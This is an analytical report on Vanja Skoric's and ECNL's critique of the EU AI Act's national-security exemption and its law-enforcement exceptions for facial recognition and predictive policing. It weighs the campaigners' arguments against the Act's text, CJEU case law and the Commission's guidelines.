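# Vanja Skoric's critique of national-security and law-enforcement exemptions in the EU AI Act

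## Vanja Skoric, her organisation and the EU AI Act

Vanja Skoric is a Croatian lawyer and Program Director at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an organisation in The Hague that works on laws governing how people organise, protest and speak out. From 2022 to 2024 ECNL campaigned over the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of the campaign concerned how much freedom successive drafts gave security services and police. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with an exemption for national security and exceptions for law enforcement, and ECNL's staff still argue against both.

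### From counter-terrorism to AI

AI is the newer part of Skoric's work. According to her author page on Just Security, a site about law and security, she has been a civil society activist since 1999, worked as a legal adviser at the Croatian organisation GONG and helped found Solidarna, a Croatian community foundation. She campaigned to change an international standard on terrorist financing as it applied to non-profits, and pressed the UN Human Rights Committee to adopt General Comment 37, its interpretation of the right of peaceful assembly. Her speaker's biography for CPDP, a conference on computers, privacy and data protection, lists law degrees from Zagreb and Amsterdam and two portfolios at ECNL, one on AI and the other on counter-terrorism and anti-money-laundering measures that affect civil society.

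The first portfolio explains a good deal about the second. The one article on Skoric's author page, Just Security's *Protecting Civil Society in Global Counterterrorism*, is about the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The task force had announced that it would look into the unintended consequences of badly applied rules, including financial exclusion. In 2017 Skoric, Lia van Broekhoven and Ben Hayes wrote about a version of this problem called "de-risking", in which banks drop non-profit customers rather than carry the risk of serving them. Lawful groups can lose their accounts without anyone intending to shut them down, when a government writes a broad rule about terrorism and banks apply it too cautiously.

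ECNL saw a similar danger in AI. Its concern is civic space, the legal and practical room people have to organise, protest and speak out. In *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (March 2022), it argued that "security" technology already affected civic space, since biometric recognition could single out protesters and the removal of supposedly terrorist content could silence activists online. It also described a constant demand to use security and military tools in other fields, so that surveillance meant to detect terrorism ends up monitoring street activism or compliance with pandemic rules. This matters to a group that defends freedom of assembly because people who expect a camera to identify them at a march may well stay at home.

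ECNL's 2022 article mostly lists kinds of misuse without counting them. In Just Security's *Emerging Tech Has a Front-Row Seat at India-Hosted UN Counterterrorism Meeting*, Marlena Wisniak, who works on technology at ECNL, announced research with seven organisations from the Global South on governments that use technology in the name of counter-terrorism to suppress dissent. She also argued that there was little or no evidence that emerging technologies prevent terrorism. By April 2024, ECNL and two partner organisations could cite uses inside the EU. ECNL's *Packed with loopholes* (2024) mentions AI that authorities had used to watch activists, to rate airline passengers as terrorism risks and to assign judges to cases. These examples show that the concern about misuse was not hypothetical, but they don't establish how common such uses were.

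Skoric is also an external doctoral candidate at the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, according to her profile on the OECD's AI policy site. She studies "inclusive normative design" for AI systems, which is roughly how to build respect for human rights into a system with the participation of the people it will affect.

### How the Act works

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, set out the four levels:

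- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act bans these uses, for example building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet.
- **High risk:** the Act allows these systems but attaches duties to them. Software that decides who is eligible for public benefits belongs here, and so do police polygraphs.
- **Limited risk:** only transparency duties apply, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
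- **Minimal risk:** the Act imposes no duties.

General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have separate rules.

Most of the Act's requirements concern high-risk systems. Their makers must write technical documentation, set up a risk management system and register the product in an EU database. Public bodies that use such systems must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, though the disclosure rules are weaker for the police.

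The law divides these duties between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions its development, and makes it available under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. Iwańska and colleagues illustrate the difference with software that scores welfare recipients for risk. If a company sells the software to several municipalities, the company is the provider and each municipality is a deployer. If Amsterdam commissions a system only for itself, or has its own staff write it, and runs it under the city's name, the city has both sets of duties. By that logic, so does a police force that builds its own software.

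All of this vocabulary comes from product safety. Iwańska and colleagues point out that the Act began as product-safety legislation, with no rights for the people affected by AI systems, and they credit civil society for the right to complain in the final text. A product-safety regulator wants to know whether a product works as specified and is fit for the market, while a human rights lawyer first asks whether the state should use it on anyone, however well it works. Much of the dispute between ECNL and the legislators comes from that difference.

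The Act fully exempts AI used exclusively for national security. It covers AI used for law enforcement, but with exceptions to its bans and disclosure rules.

### From proposal to law

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act excluded only AI for military purposes. In the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, a compromise text from the Slovenian presidency extended the exclusion to national security. ECNL wrote its amendments of March 2022 in response to that text, before any of it was final.

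The Council settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023. Parliament, Council and Commission then entered the trilogue, the closed negotiations that settle the final text of a law. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) shows the versions they had to reconcile, with the Commission's original, Parliament's amendments and the Council's version side by side in one table. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024, and adoption was complete that May. The bans began to apply in early 2025, with most of the remaining rules due in 2026.

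A Commission proposal would change the Act in the name of simplification. On 26 March 2026, members of the European Parliament adopted amendments to the proposal and sent it back for negotiation with the other institutions. The Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote.

ECNL and its partners also objected to the process. In their April 2024 analysis, ECNL and two co-signing groups wrote that business lobbyists, police representatives and security services had great influence on the law, while rights groups got little hearing, least of all in the Council and the trilogue. They do not count meetings or trace any amendment to a lobbyist, so this is best read as testimony from participants who had lost several of the arguments that mattered most to them. They did not lose every argument. ECNL's *Integrating civic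 space safeguards in technology regulation in the EU* says that the organisation contributed to the bans on the most harmful systems, and lists the duty of public authorities to assess effects on fundamental rights among the improvements that campaigners secured. This is also a campaigner's own estimate, and because many groups lobbied for the same things, it is hard to say how much any one of them influenced the law.

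### Who signed what

Most of the documents behind what this report calls Skoric's critique are collective, and several name no individual. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), the amendment paper that the March article presented, makes the fullest case on national security. ECNL drafted it, and seven other organisations endorsed it: European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ARTICLE 19, Electronic Frontier Finland, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Panoptykon Foundation. The April 2024 analysis is by ECNL, Liberties and the European Civic Forum. ECNL also wrote *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* with the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Skoric leads ECNL's work on AI, so she quite possibly contributed to some of these texts, but her post is not evidence that she wrote them. The arguments are those of the organisations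 that signed them.

The August 2024 report names five authors, all from ECNL: Karolina Iwańska, Skoric, Francesca Fanucci, Berna Keskindemir and Sushruta Kokkula. The European AI & Society Fund, which makes grants in this field, commissioned it as a guide to what campaigners and their funders should do once the Act was law. Its recommendations deserve some caution, because they include paying for research, advocacy and litigation of the sort that ECNL itself does. The authors also warn funders that "longtermist" and effective altruist groups, which concentrate on existential risk, may draw attention away from the harms AI already causes.

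On the law itself, the report takes the same position as the institutional analysis from four months earlier, sometimes in the same words. Both describe safeguards "riddled with far-reaching exceptions", especially for law enforcement and migration. A text that lists Skoric among its five authors therefore agrees with ECNL's position on the main points, though nobody can say which author wrote which sentence.

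Beyond that report, few signed articles, interviews or recorded remarks by Skoric on the AI Act exist from 2022 to 2024. She spoke on a panel about AI ethics and regulation on 19 June 2024, but the record, Digital Watch's *Main Topic 3* (2024), is a machine-generated summary whose publisher does not vouch for its accuracy, so it is not a safe source for quoting her. EDRi's *Croatia in preparation for AI Law* (2025) reports in a single sentence that she opened a May 2025 event for journalists and activists in Zagreb with a talk on how AI can threaten privacy and equality. Her colleagues often write ECNL's signed commentary. For example, Prabu and Wisniak (2026) wrote the organisation's most detailed recent article on the exemption, *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*.

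*Human rights in AI impact assessment*, a 2023 academic paper by Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, is the best evidence of how Skoric herself approaches these questions. It examines how public bodies assess the risks of their AI systems in practice, based on interviews with 15 people who develop or assess such systems in Dutch institutions. Most of the projects had no official process for judging a system's impact, and it was often unclear who had the authority to stop one. Some teams were trying out IAMA, a Dutch questionnaire on human rights and algorithms. They brought in their legal and privacy officers late and got stuck on the questions about proportionality, such as whether to prefer an alternative that works slightly less well but intrudes less on people's rights. The paper also criticises the draft AI Act because providers would assess themselves, only for systems on a closed list, with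 no clear outside oversight and no method grounded in rights. It proposes a test adapted from human rights law. An institution would ask whether the system's purpose is lawful, whether the system achieves that purpose, and whether the system is necessary and proportionate given its effect on people's rights. Where the law treats an infringement as unacceptable, the institution should not develop the system. The paper also calls for outside assessors or oversight, mandatory consultation of people beyond the institution, and publication of the findings.

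Fifteen interviews in one country can't support much generalisation, and the interviewees were all insiders, so the study leaves out the people whom these systems score or sort. A harder problem is that the Dutch teams struggled most with weighing a system's benefits against people's rights, and the proposed test requires more of this weighing. The paper argues that decades of case law on this kind of balancing give institutions firmer guidance than ethical principles do. That seems right, but it is only a partial answer, as the researchers had not tried the test on a real system.

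Still, the paper connects Skoric's research with ECNL's lobbying. In its proposals on impact assessment, ECNL (2022) had already cited IAMA as proof that governments were willing to put such duties on the users of AI, and had asked for obligations on all providers and users in proportion to risk. In May 2023 it ran a conference session on involving affected people in these assessments, with a framework that drew on input from more than 130 people (ECNL, *Whose digital future?*, 2023). A short remark in the paper also bears directly on the exemption. When Skoric and colleagues explain what counts as a properly stated purpose for an AI system, they give "addressing crime" and "protection of national security" as examples of answers that are too vague to assess.

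## The exemption for national security

However vague national security may be as a stated purpose, an AI system that serves it exclusively falls outside the AI Act altogether.

### How national security entered the text

In November 2021, Slovenia's presidency of the Council added the words "or national security" to the Commission's exclusion for AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" (*Presidency compromise text*, 2021). In the *EU Council AI Act progress report* (2021), the presidency described this as the main change to the law's scope and justified it by the treaty rule that national security is the sole responsibility of member states. The Council kept the exclusion in its negotiating position of late 2022. A number of governments wanted it, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*.

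Under Article 2 of the final EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the law does not affect member states' competences in national security. It also exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used, modified or not, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so private contractors get it as well as intelligence agencies. It extends to systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU for the same purposes.

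Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, deals with systems that change purpose. If the police use a system built for national security in their own work, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use and the police must ensure the system complies. A company that sells one system for both security and policing has a provider's duties from the start, though an intelligence agency that buys it can still use it for national security outside the Act. Conversely, a police system leaves the Act's scope when an agency uses it for national security.

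The blanket exemption for national security had been in the Council's text since November 2021, and ECNL had campaigned against it since March 2022. ECNL, Liberties and the European Civic Forum were therefore wrong to write in April 2024 that it came in "at the last stages of opaque trilogue negotiations". The trilogue did settle the final wording. When the Council of the EU (2023) summarised the December deal, it mentioned national security only as a competence that the Act would not affect, and described the exemption for particular systems as covering military and defence uses. The published law also names national security in that exemption. The summary may have been loosely worded, but Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, also dates the final provision to the end of the trilogue. A fairer complaint would be that the Council held on to its exclusion for two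 years and then won it in closed negotiations.

### ECNL's argument

ECNL's 2022 amendment paper starts from the Commission's four aims for the Act: safe systems that respect existing law, legal certainty for investors, better enforcement and a single market for trustworthy AI. None of these is security policy. ECNL argued that governments would remain free to set that policy, while the Act would ensure that their tools were accurate, robust and secure and worked as specified. If the law exempted the security services, they could end up using unreliable software where mistakes do the most harm.

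This argument works well for the technical requirements but less well for the bans. Requiring software to be accurate does not regulate how an intelligence service does its job, but the Act's ban on building face databases from scraped photographs does. ECNL wanted the bans to apply as well, so it needed more than an argument about product safety.

The rest of ECNL's case is that the national-security label is unstable. Police and intelligence services increasingly work together, and developers do not build one tool for a drug investigation and another for a bomb threat. ECNL concluded that nobody can define a technology in advance as exclusively for national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware made by the company NSO Group. Pegasus was nominally a national-security product, but government agencies also used it for law enforcement, and in ECNL's account some of them spied on ministers,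 journalists and protesters. Pegasus is a fair analogy whether or not it contains any AI, because its stated purpose was a poor guide to how its buyers used it. If the label is that flexible, systems that the Act bans could also be "resuscitated", as ECNL put it, by a government that invokes national security.

ECNL proposed to strike national security from the exclusions. Any exemption for member states' security uses would not override EU law on activities that EU law already governs. ECNL also wanted to limit the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy, because the scope of "military purposes" was unclear. For example, it might or might not cover soldiers using face recognition on a peacekeeping mission. The paper also calls for a test of strict necessity and proportionality, but the proposed article does not include it, so the courts would have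 had to draw it from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The final law partly addresses this criticism. Slovenia's draft exempted systems "developed or used" exclusively for national security, so a system developed for that purpose might have stayed exempt however it was later used. Because of the words "in so far" and recital 24, the Act now applies to such a system when the police use it.

In August 2023, ECNL lawyer Francesca Fanucci and Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots opposed blanket exemptions for military and security systems. They asked for risk and impact assessments before deployment and throughout use, according to ECNL's summary of their blog post. In September, more than 60 organisations signed *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, an open letter that ECNL drafted with Liberties and the European Civic Forum and that Amnesty International published. The signatories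 called on legislators to reject the Council's change to Article 2. They accepted that national security can sometimes justify restrictions on rights, but wanted exceptions from the Act assessed case by case. They did not say who should make that assessment, or whether it should come before a system is in use.

The same case-by-case test appears in the August 2024 report by Iwańska and colleagues, the fullest statement on the exemption that carries Skoric's name. They object that security work and law enforcement overlap, while the Act exempts the first and covers the second. They also write that national security has no clear definition. That goes too far, since the CJEU gave one in 2020 and ECNL had quoted it in 2022. It would be more accurate to say that the Act does not define the term and that the Court's definition is broad.

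A member state could ask the CJEU to annul Article 2 for infringing the Charter, but only within two months of the Act's publication in July 2024. Iwańska and colleagues thought this "might be a lost battle", because no country had firmly opposed the exemption in the negotiations. For the longer term, they suggested litigation in national courts, which can refer questions about the exemption's scope to the CJEU. They also suggested lobbying governments to write the Act's safeguards into national security law.

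### The treaty and the Court

Governments base their case for the exemption on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 of the AI Act adds a practical reason, that security work has its own operational needs and national rules. This reason has some merit, because the Act requires providers to document and register their systems, and an intelligence service may have good reason to hide that it owns a system at all. The EU's legislators can also reasonably say that their power to decide what a law on AI covers allows them to exclude some uses.

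The main authority on the other side is *La Quadrature du Net*, an October 2020 CJEU judgment on national laws that required telecoms companies to retain customer data. ECNL relied on paragraph 99, where the Court accepted that member states define their own essential security interests but held that a national-security aim alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". It also relied on paragraph 135, where the Court defined national security as the state's interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. That includes preventing and punishing acts, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitution, politics, economy or society.

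So the governments can note that the Court treats counter-terrorism as national security, and their critics can reply that invoking national security does not settle the matter. But paragraph 99 concerns a state that cites security to escape an EU law that otherwise applies to it, whereas the EU's own legislature wrote the exemption in the AI Act. The judgment gives courts good reason to read the exemption strictly, but weaker reason to strike it down. ECNL and its partners wrote in 2024 that the exemption "goes against the established jurisprudence" of the Court, which is a more certain claim than these two paragraphs support.

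Vogiatzoglou concludes, more specifically, that the exemption arguably contradicts case law that ranks above the Act. On this reading, the Court limited the national-security exception in paragraphs 102 to 104 to activities the state carries out entirely by itself. Once a government obliges private companies to take part, in a field that EU law touches, EU law applies. Article 2(3) exempts every type of entity without making that distinction. After the judgment, member states had tried to put an almost identical clause into a proposed regulation on electronic privacy, so the wording was probably deliberate.

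It is less clear whether that case law binds the legislature here, because the Court was dealing with electronic communications. Prabu and Wisniak want the courts to apply these rulings strictly, but even they list whether the rulings extend to AI systems as an open question.

Later judgments have made national security harder to invoke. In *SpaceNet* and *Telekom Deutschland*, as Prabu and Wisniak report, the Court required a threat to be "genuine and present or foreseeable" before a state could order indiscriminate data retention for a limited period. The Court has also held that road safety and the organisation of the justice system fall outside national security. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published in February 2025, cite those two rulings and adopt the definition from *La Quadrature du Net* for the AI Act. The guidelines are the most important official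 reading of the exemption so far, and a largely narrow one, but they are not binding. Only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A camera at a protest

Suppose a company sells a live face-recognition system for national security only, and an intelligence service buys it to look for members of a terrorist cell. Neither has any duties under the Act. If the city police later borrow the system for an afternoon to look for wanted people at a demonstration, the Act applies to that use because it is law enforcement. Under the European Commission's reading, the police must verify that the system complies before they use it. The Act's ban on live face recognition in public places also applies to them, with its exceptions for certain searches and threats.

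The police could not avoid this by saying they feared an attack. One of the ban's exceptions, for preventing terrorist attacks, would be pointless if the Act did not cover counter-terrorism policing. The guidelines likewise state that the Act covers the police whenever they use AI to prevent crime or threats to public security.

Suppose instead that the intelligence service itself runs the system over the same march to gather intelligence. According to the European Commission, the Act does not cover live face recognition used for national security by an agency or by a private operator working for it. The people in the crowd could not tell the difference. ECNL's warning about "resuscitated" systems was correct in this case.

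The agency would still need a real national-security purpose, and an ordinary protest should not count as one. Vogiatzoglou explains that the Court, in paragraphs 136 and 137 of *La Quadrature du Net*, distinguished threats to national security from the general risk of tensions and disturbances, even serious ones, which belongs to public security. Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can apply this distinction neatly, especially a company that has to decide what it is selling before the threat exists. Verification is a bigger difficulty. ECNL and its partners wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how anyone could verify that a security use was justified, or how the people affected could challenge it. This seems to me the strongest part of their case, and it holds whether or not Article 2(3) is valid.

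### How much difference the exemption makes

Vogiatzoglou expects the exemption to matter less than its wording suggests. EU data protection law also excludes national security, but the CJEU has interpreted that exclusion narrowly. If an agency's system runs on personal data that an internet provider or the police first collected, data protection law and the Charter still apply. Security agencies also often lack the money and skill to build their own AI, so they buy it from companies that want other customers. A company that also sells to the police must comply with the Act or maintain a second version of its product, which might not be profitable. Vogiatzoglou suggests the exemption could turn out to be more of a "power play" than a rule anyone uses.

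In *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, reports that French intelligence, German state police forces and the EU police agency Europol all use Gotham, a data-analysis platform from the American company Palantir. The think tank sees this as a sign of how far the exemption reaches, and writes that the Act does not apply when these agencies invoke national security. For Europol, that claim conflicts with the European Commission's guidelines, which place the activities of Europol and the border agency Frontex within the Act.

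Still, the commercial argument protects people only from badly made products. Under recital 24, an intelligence agency can buy a fully compliant system and then use it in ways the Act would forbid to others. Data protection law may limit this use, but only if someone discovers it and brings a case.

Human rights treaties also still apply. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has adopted its own AI convention, which contains a similar exemption for national security in Article 3(2). Vogiatzoglou finds this hard to justify, since the European Convention on Human Rights has no such general exclusion, but notes that the AI convention includes a reminder of states' existing human rights obligations. ECNL and its partners blamed the AI Act for swaying the decision to include the exemption in the convention. This influence is plausible but difficult to prove,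 because negotiators on both texts were already considering a national security exemption when Fanucci and Connolly wrote in August 2023.

### Security claims in practice

Spain provides the best-documented case of a government invoking national security too broadly. In 2017 it introduced BOSCO, a system that decides who receives vouchers to help pay for electricity. The civil society organisation Civio asked for the source code in 2018, and the government refused, citing national security. In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court rejected that justification and ordered the government to provide access, as Prabu and Wisniak recount. They also describe a case from Serbia, where a 2021 law introduced algorithmic decisions into the welfare system and critics feared discrimination against Roma people. When Serbia's equality commissioner asked for access to the algorithm, the Serbian government also refused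 on national-security grounds.

Both systems predate the AI Act, and Serbia is outside the EU, so neither government was relying on Article 2(3). Their claims also differed from the one the exemption requires. A government can argue that publishing a program's code would endanger security without arguing that the program's purpose is security, and only the second argument would bring the exemption into play. A court seems very unlikely to accept that electricity vouchers serve national security exclusively. The two cases do support the worry about verification, because officials invoked security over welfare software, and in Spain it took about seven years to overturn the refusal.

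France's surveillance algorithms are closer to what the exemption covers. A 2015 law allowed its intelligence services to analyse large sets of communications metadata by algorithm to look for terrorist activity, and a 2024 law authorised an experimental algorithm to detect foreign interference. Prabu and Wisniak describe the scope and safeguards of the counter-terrorism programme as opaque. If these tools serve national security alone, safeguards must come from French law and oversight rather than the AI Act. Hungary, by contrast, had not invoked the exemption for its use of face recognition against protesters when Prabu and Wisniak wrote in February 2026.

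The simplification law that was still under negotiation in March 2026 passed that July as the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It amends other paragraphs of Article 2 but leaves the exemption in Article 2(3) unchanged. The Centre for Future Generations had already judged it unlikely that the Act would be extended to national security in a political climate that favoured lighter regulation. A year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recorded that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice. There is no known CJEU ruling on Article 2(3) either, so the limits of the exemption still rest on the Commission's non-binding guidelines and on judgments about other laws.

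## Limits on facial recognition and predictive policing

Police forces do not share the intelligence services' exemption, so they must follow Article 5 of the Act, which lists banned practices. The entry that matters most for protesters is on remote biometric identification (RBI), identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. The Act is much stricter about "real-time" RBI, which police do live, than about "post" RBI, which they do later on recordings.

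### Live identification

Under Article 5(1)(h), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, police may not use real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding a missing person, or a specific victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
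- locating or identifying a suspect in an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

These exceptions apply only in countries that pass a national law authorising them, and a government can adopt all, some or none. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, after finding that it is necessary, proportionate and limited in time, place and the people it targets. The police must also first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. They may use it only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, and a match alone cannot justify a decision that harms someone's legal position.

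In an urgent case the police can switch the system on at once, ask for approval within 24 hours, and register it later. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results, though this does not undo an arrest they have already made. Iwańska and colleagues write that the police can also delay the impact assessment, but the urgency clauses mention only approval and registration.

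These conditions rule out using live cameras to list everyone at a demonstration, but they do not stop the police from scanning the whole crowd, because finding one person on a watchlist requires checking every face.

### Searching recordings

Police can search recordings under far looser conditions. Article 26(10), set out on the *Article 26* page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, covers any criminal offence, with no minimum sentence, and does not require a national law. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, police must request approval beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence.

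That exception covers the situation most likely to follow a protest, in which the police have a picture of someone who threw a bottle and want to identify them. The rule does forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person. In the consultation on how to apply the bans, rights groups called for a full ban on retrospective identification, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation*.

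Because the two regimes differ so much, the boundary between "live" and "post" identification matters. Recital 17, in a copy published by the data protection firm DATUREX, rules out escaping the ban through "minor delays" and treats identification as "post" only after a significant delay. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. This test makes sense for arrests, because police who identify someone still at the scene can act immediately, but it gives less protection to someone who fears being fined later by mail.

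Article 26(10) is also not in force. The European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 in their July 2026 amendments. For systems that public authorities already use by then, the deadline can be as late as August 2030. Until the rule applies, searches of recordings are subject only to data protection law, national law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

### The partial bans

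Three other bans in Article 5 concern tools that police use or might want to use, and each leaves them some room.

The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that use people's bodily data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". ECNL and its partners called this a blanket exception for law enforcement in April 2024. Four months later, Iwańska and colleagues described it more narrowly, as an exception for labelling and filtering. The sentence is drafted badly enough to support either reading, but the narrower one fits better with the Act's preamble, which gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. Iwańska and colleagues also point out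 that the list of banned inferences omits gender identity, health and disability.

ECNL and its partners gave the cameras at the 2024 Paris Olympics as an example of biometric categorisation that the Act would allow, but the French law of May 2023 does not support this. It permitted software that scanned video for predetermined events, such as an abandoned bag, a surge in a crowd or a person lying on the ground, and expressly barred it from processing biometric data or using facial recognition. Critics can fairly reply that software has to analyse bodies to notice that somebody has fallen, but detecting a fall does not involve inferring anyone's religion or politics. In 2026, ECNL staff wrote that the Act prohibits these cameras. This contradicts the earlier claim and is no more convincing, because software that neither identifies people nor infers their sensitive traits falls outside both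 biometric bans. The cameras may still be objectionable as mass surveillance, which would be a reason to ban them, but the EU did not adopt such a ban.

The AI Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so the ban does not cover policing or migration. Iwańska and colleagues consider the technology pseudoscientific and its risks gravest in those two areas. If a system cannot reliably tell whether a pupil is attentive, there is little reason to trust it to judge whether a suspect is honest.

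On predictive policing, Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. So the police may not rate a resident as a likely burglar from his age, address and family background, but they may use software to help assess a man whose fingerprints they found at the scene. ECNL summarizes the ban as applying only when a system is not supporting a police officer's assessment, which omits the requirement for prior facts and makes the exception sound wider than it is. The word "solely" is a more serious weakness, since a force could add another factor to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies.

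The ban also leaves out predictions about places. Iwańska and colleagues say that police forces in the EU use these predictions widely and that they reinforce racism in policing. If police patrol a neighbourhood heavily, they record more crime there, and software trained on those records sends them back. Residents of that neighbourhood then face more stops than people elsewhere, even though nobody has profiled them individually.

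### What governments wanted

In June 2023, the European Parliament called for a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance, as Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU* reports. The December negotiations replaced that position with the current exceptions.

Investigate Europe, a team of journalists, obtained more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors and reported in January 2025 on how governments had pushed for this result. France pressed hardest. In November 2022 its representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence be kept "at all costs", and eight other countries later backed the French position. A year later France, Italy, Hungary and four other governments wanted to lengthen the list of crimes that justify live facial recognition. Several governments wanted to add dozens of offences, but the final list has 16. Greece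 demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones, and the Act's preamble excludes both from its definition of publicly accessible spaces.

The documents also record the governments' reasons. Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". France wanted police to be able to search for a person by a badge or accessory that expresses a political or religious belief, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. This is narrower than a power to sort a crowd by religion, though the same software might do both.

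The public argument for live facial recognition is that it can help in emergencies. If a child disappears at a railway station, the technology may find her face in minutes, which officers watching dozens of screens cannot do. The same argument applies to a known bomber on his way to a target. Governments also accepted real restrictions in return, including independent approval of each use. A participant in the final talks described this approval to Investigate Europe as an achievement, and said negotiators reached the bans at six in the morning after bargaining all night.

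A city has to install the cameras and software before a child goes missing if police are to use them in the search. The exceptions limit when police may run a search, but the equipment stays in place, and people on the street cannot tell whether it is on. However, Investigate Europe overstates the problem when it writes that police with national-security concerns could freely target political protests. As the previous section explained, an officer cannot exempt a police operation from the Act just by invoking national security.

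Campaigners had some success. In 2021 the Commission proposed bans on subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring and live RBI by police. Legislators later added bans on crime prediction, face scraping, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter on Article 5, credits groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in protecting fundamental rights. The April 2024 analysis warned that the bans were likely to become "empty declarations", but Iwańska and colleagues, Skoric among them, later called Article 5 "a major win for civil society advocacy" before listing its exceptions. The later judgment seems better supported, because police now need a specific law and a judge's approval to use live facial recognition, and in many countries they previously needed neither.

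### Cameras and protesters

ECNL and its partners argue that the exceptions threaten freedom of assembly because they would allow the authorities "to identify, harass or arrest" protesters. Their full argument is that when cameras can identify people in a crowd, the fear of being harassed or arrested as a result deters others from protesting.

*Glukhin v Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in July 2023, is good evidence for the first two steps. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist whom the authorities were prosecuting over protests. Police found pictures of him on Telegram and identified him. A week later they arrested him in the underground, and a court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. Russia did not deny using facial recognition and offered no other explanation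 of how the police had found him, so the judges accepted that it had been used. They found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. The Court held that using facial recognition against a peaceful protester in this way was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law, though it did not condemn the technology in general.

Under the AI Act, the Moscow police could not lawfully have used live cameras to catch Glukhin, because his offence was minor and is not in Annex II. It is less clear whether the Act would have prohibited the search that began with the Telegram pictures, because that was "post" identification of a suspect from a photograph. If the offence counted as criminal, Article 26(10) might not require a judge's approval. A lawyer for someone in his position would do better to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights.

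Deterrence, the last step, is a reasonable expectation, but the evidence for it is weaker and nobody has shown how large the effect is. The Court accepted that facial recognition could have a chilling effect on protest, but it was reasoning about likely consequences and had no measurements. Recital 32 of the Act also acknowledges that live RBI may "indirectly dissuade the exercise of the freedom of assembly". In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, 38% of respondents aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition, though people do not always do what they tell a survey they would. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) measured actual behaviour and found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. But reading an encyclopaedia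 at home is very different from joining a march, where people take courage from those around them.

### Whether the ban invites authorisation

ECNL and its partners also argue that a ban with exceptions can legitimise the practice it restricts. National authorities had already used data protection law to stop particular uses of facial recognition. Governments could now cite the AI Act in passing laws to authorise those uses. Iwańska and colleagues expressed the same worry more strongly in August 2024, warning against "creating a blueprint for how to conduct mass biometric surveillance".

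This could well happen, because a minister can present a national law as the routine implementation of an EU rule. Yet the Act does not oblige any country to authorise live RBI, and it lets countries adopt stricter rules, including a full ban. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reports that the European Commission issued a statement reminding governments of this after negotiators settled the technical details in early 2024. The Act also leaves data protection law in force, so falling within an exception does not in itself make a previously unlawful use lawful.

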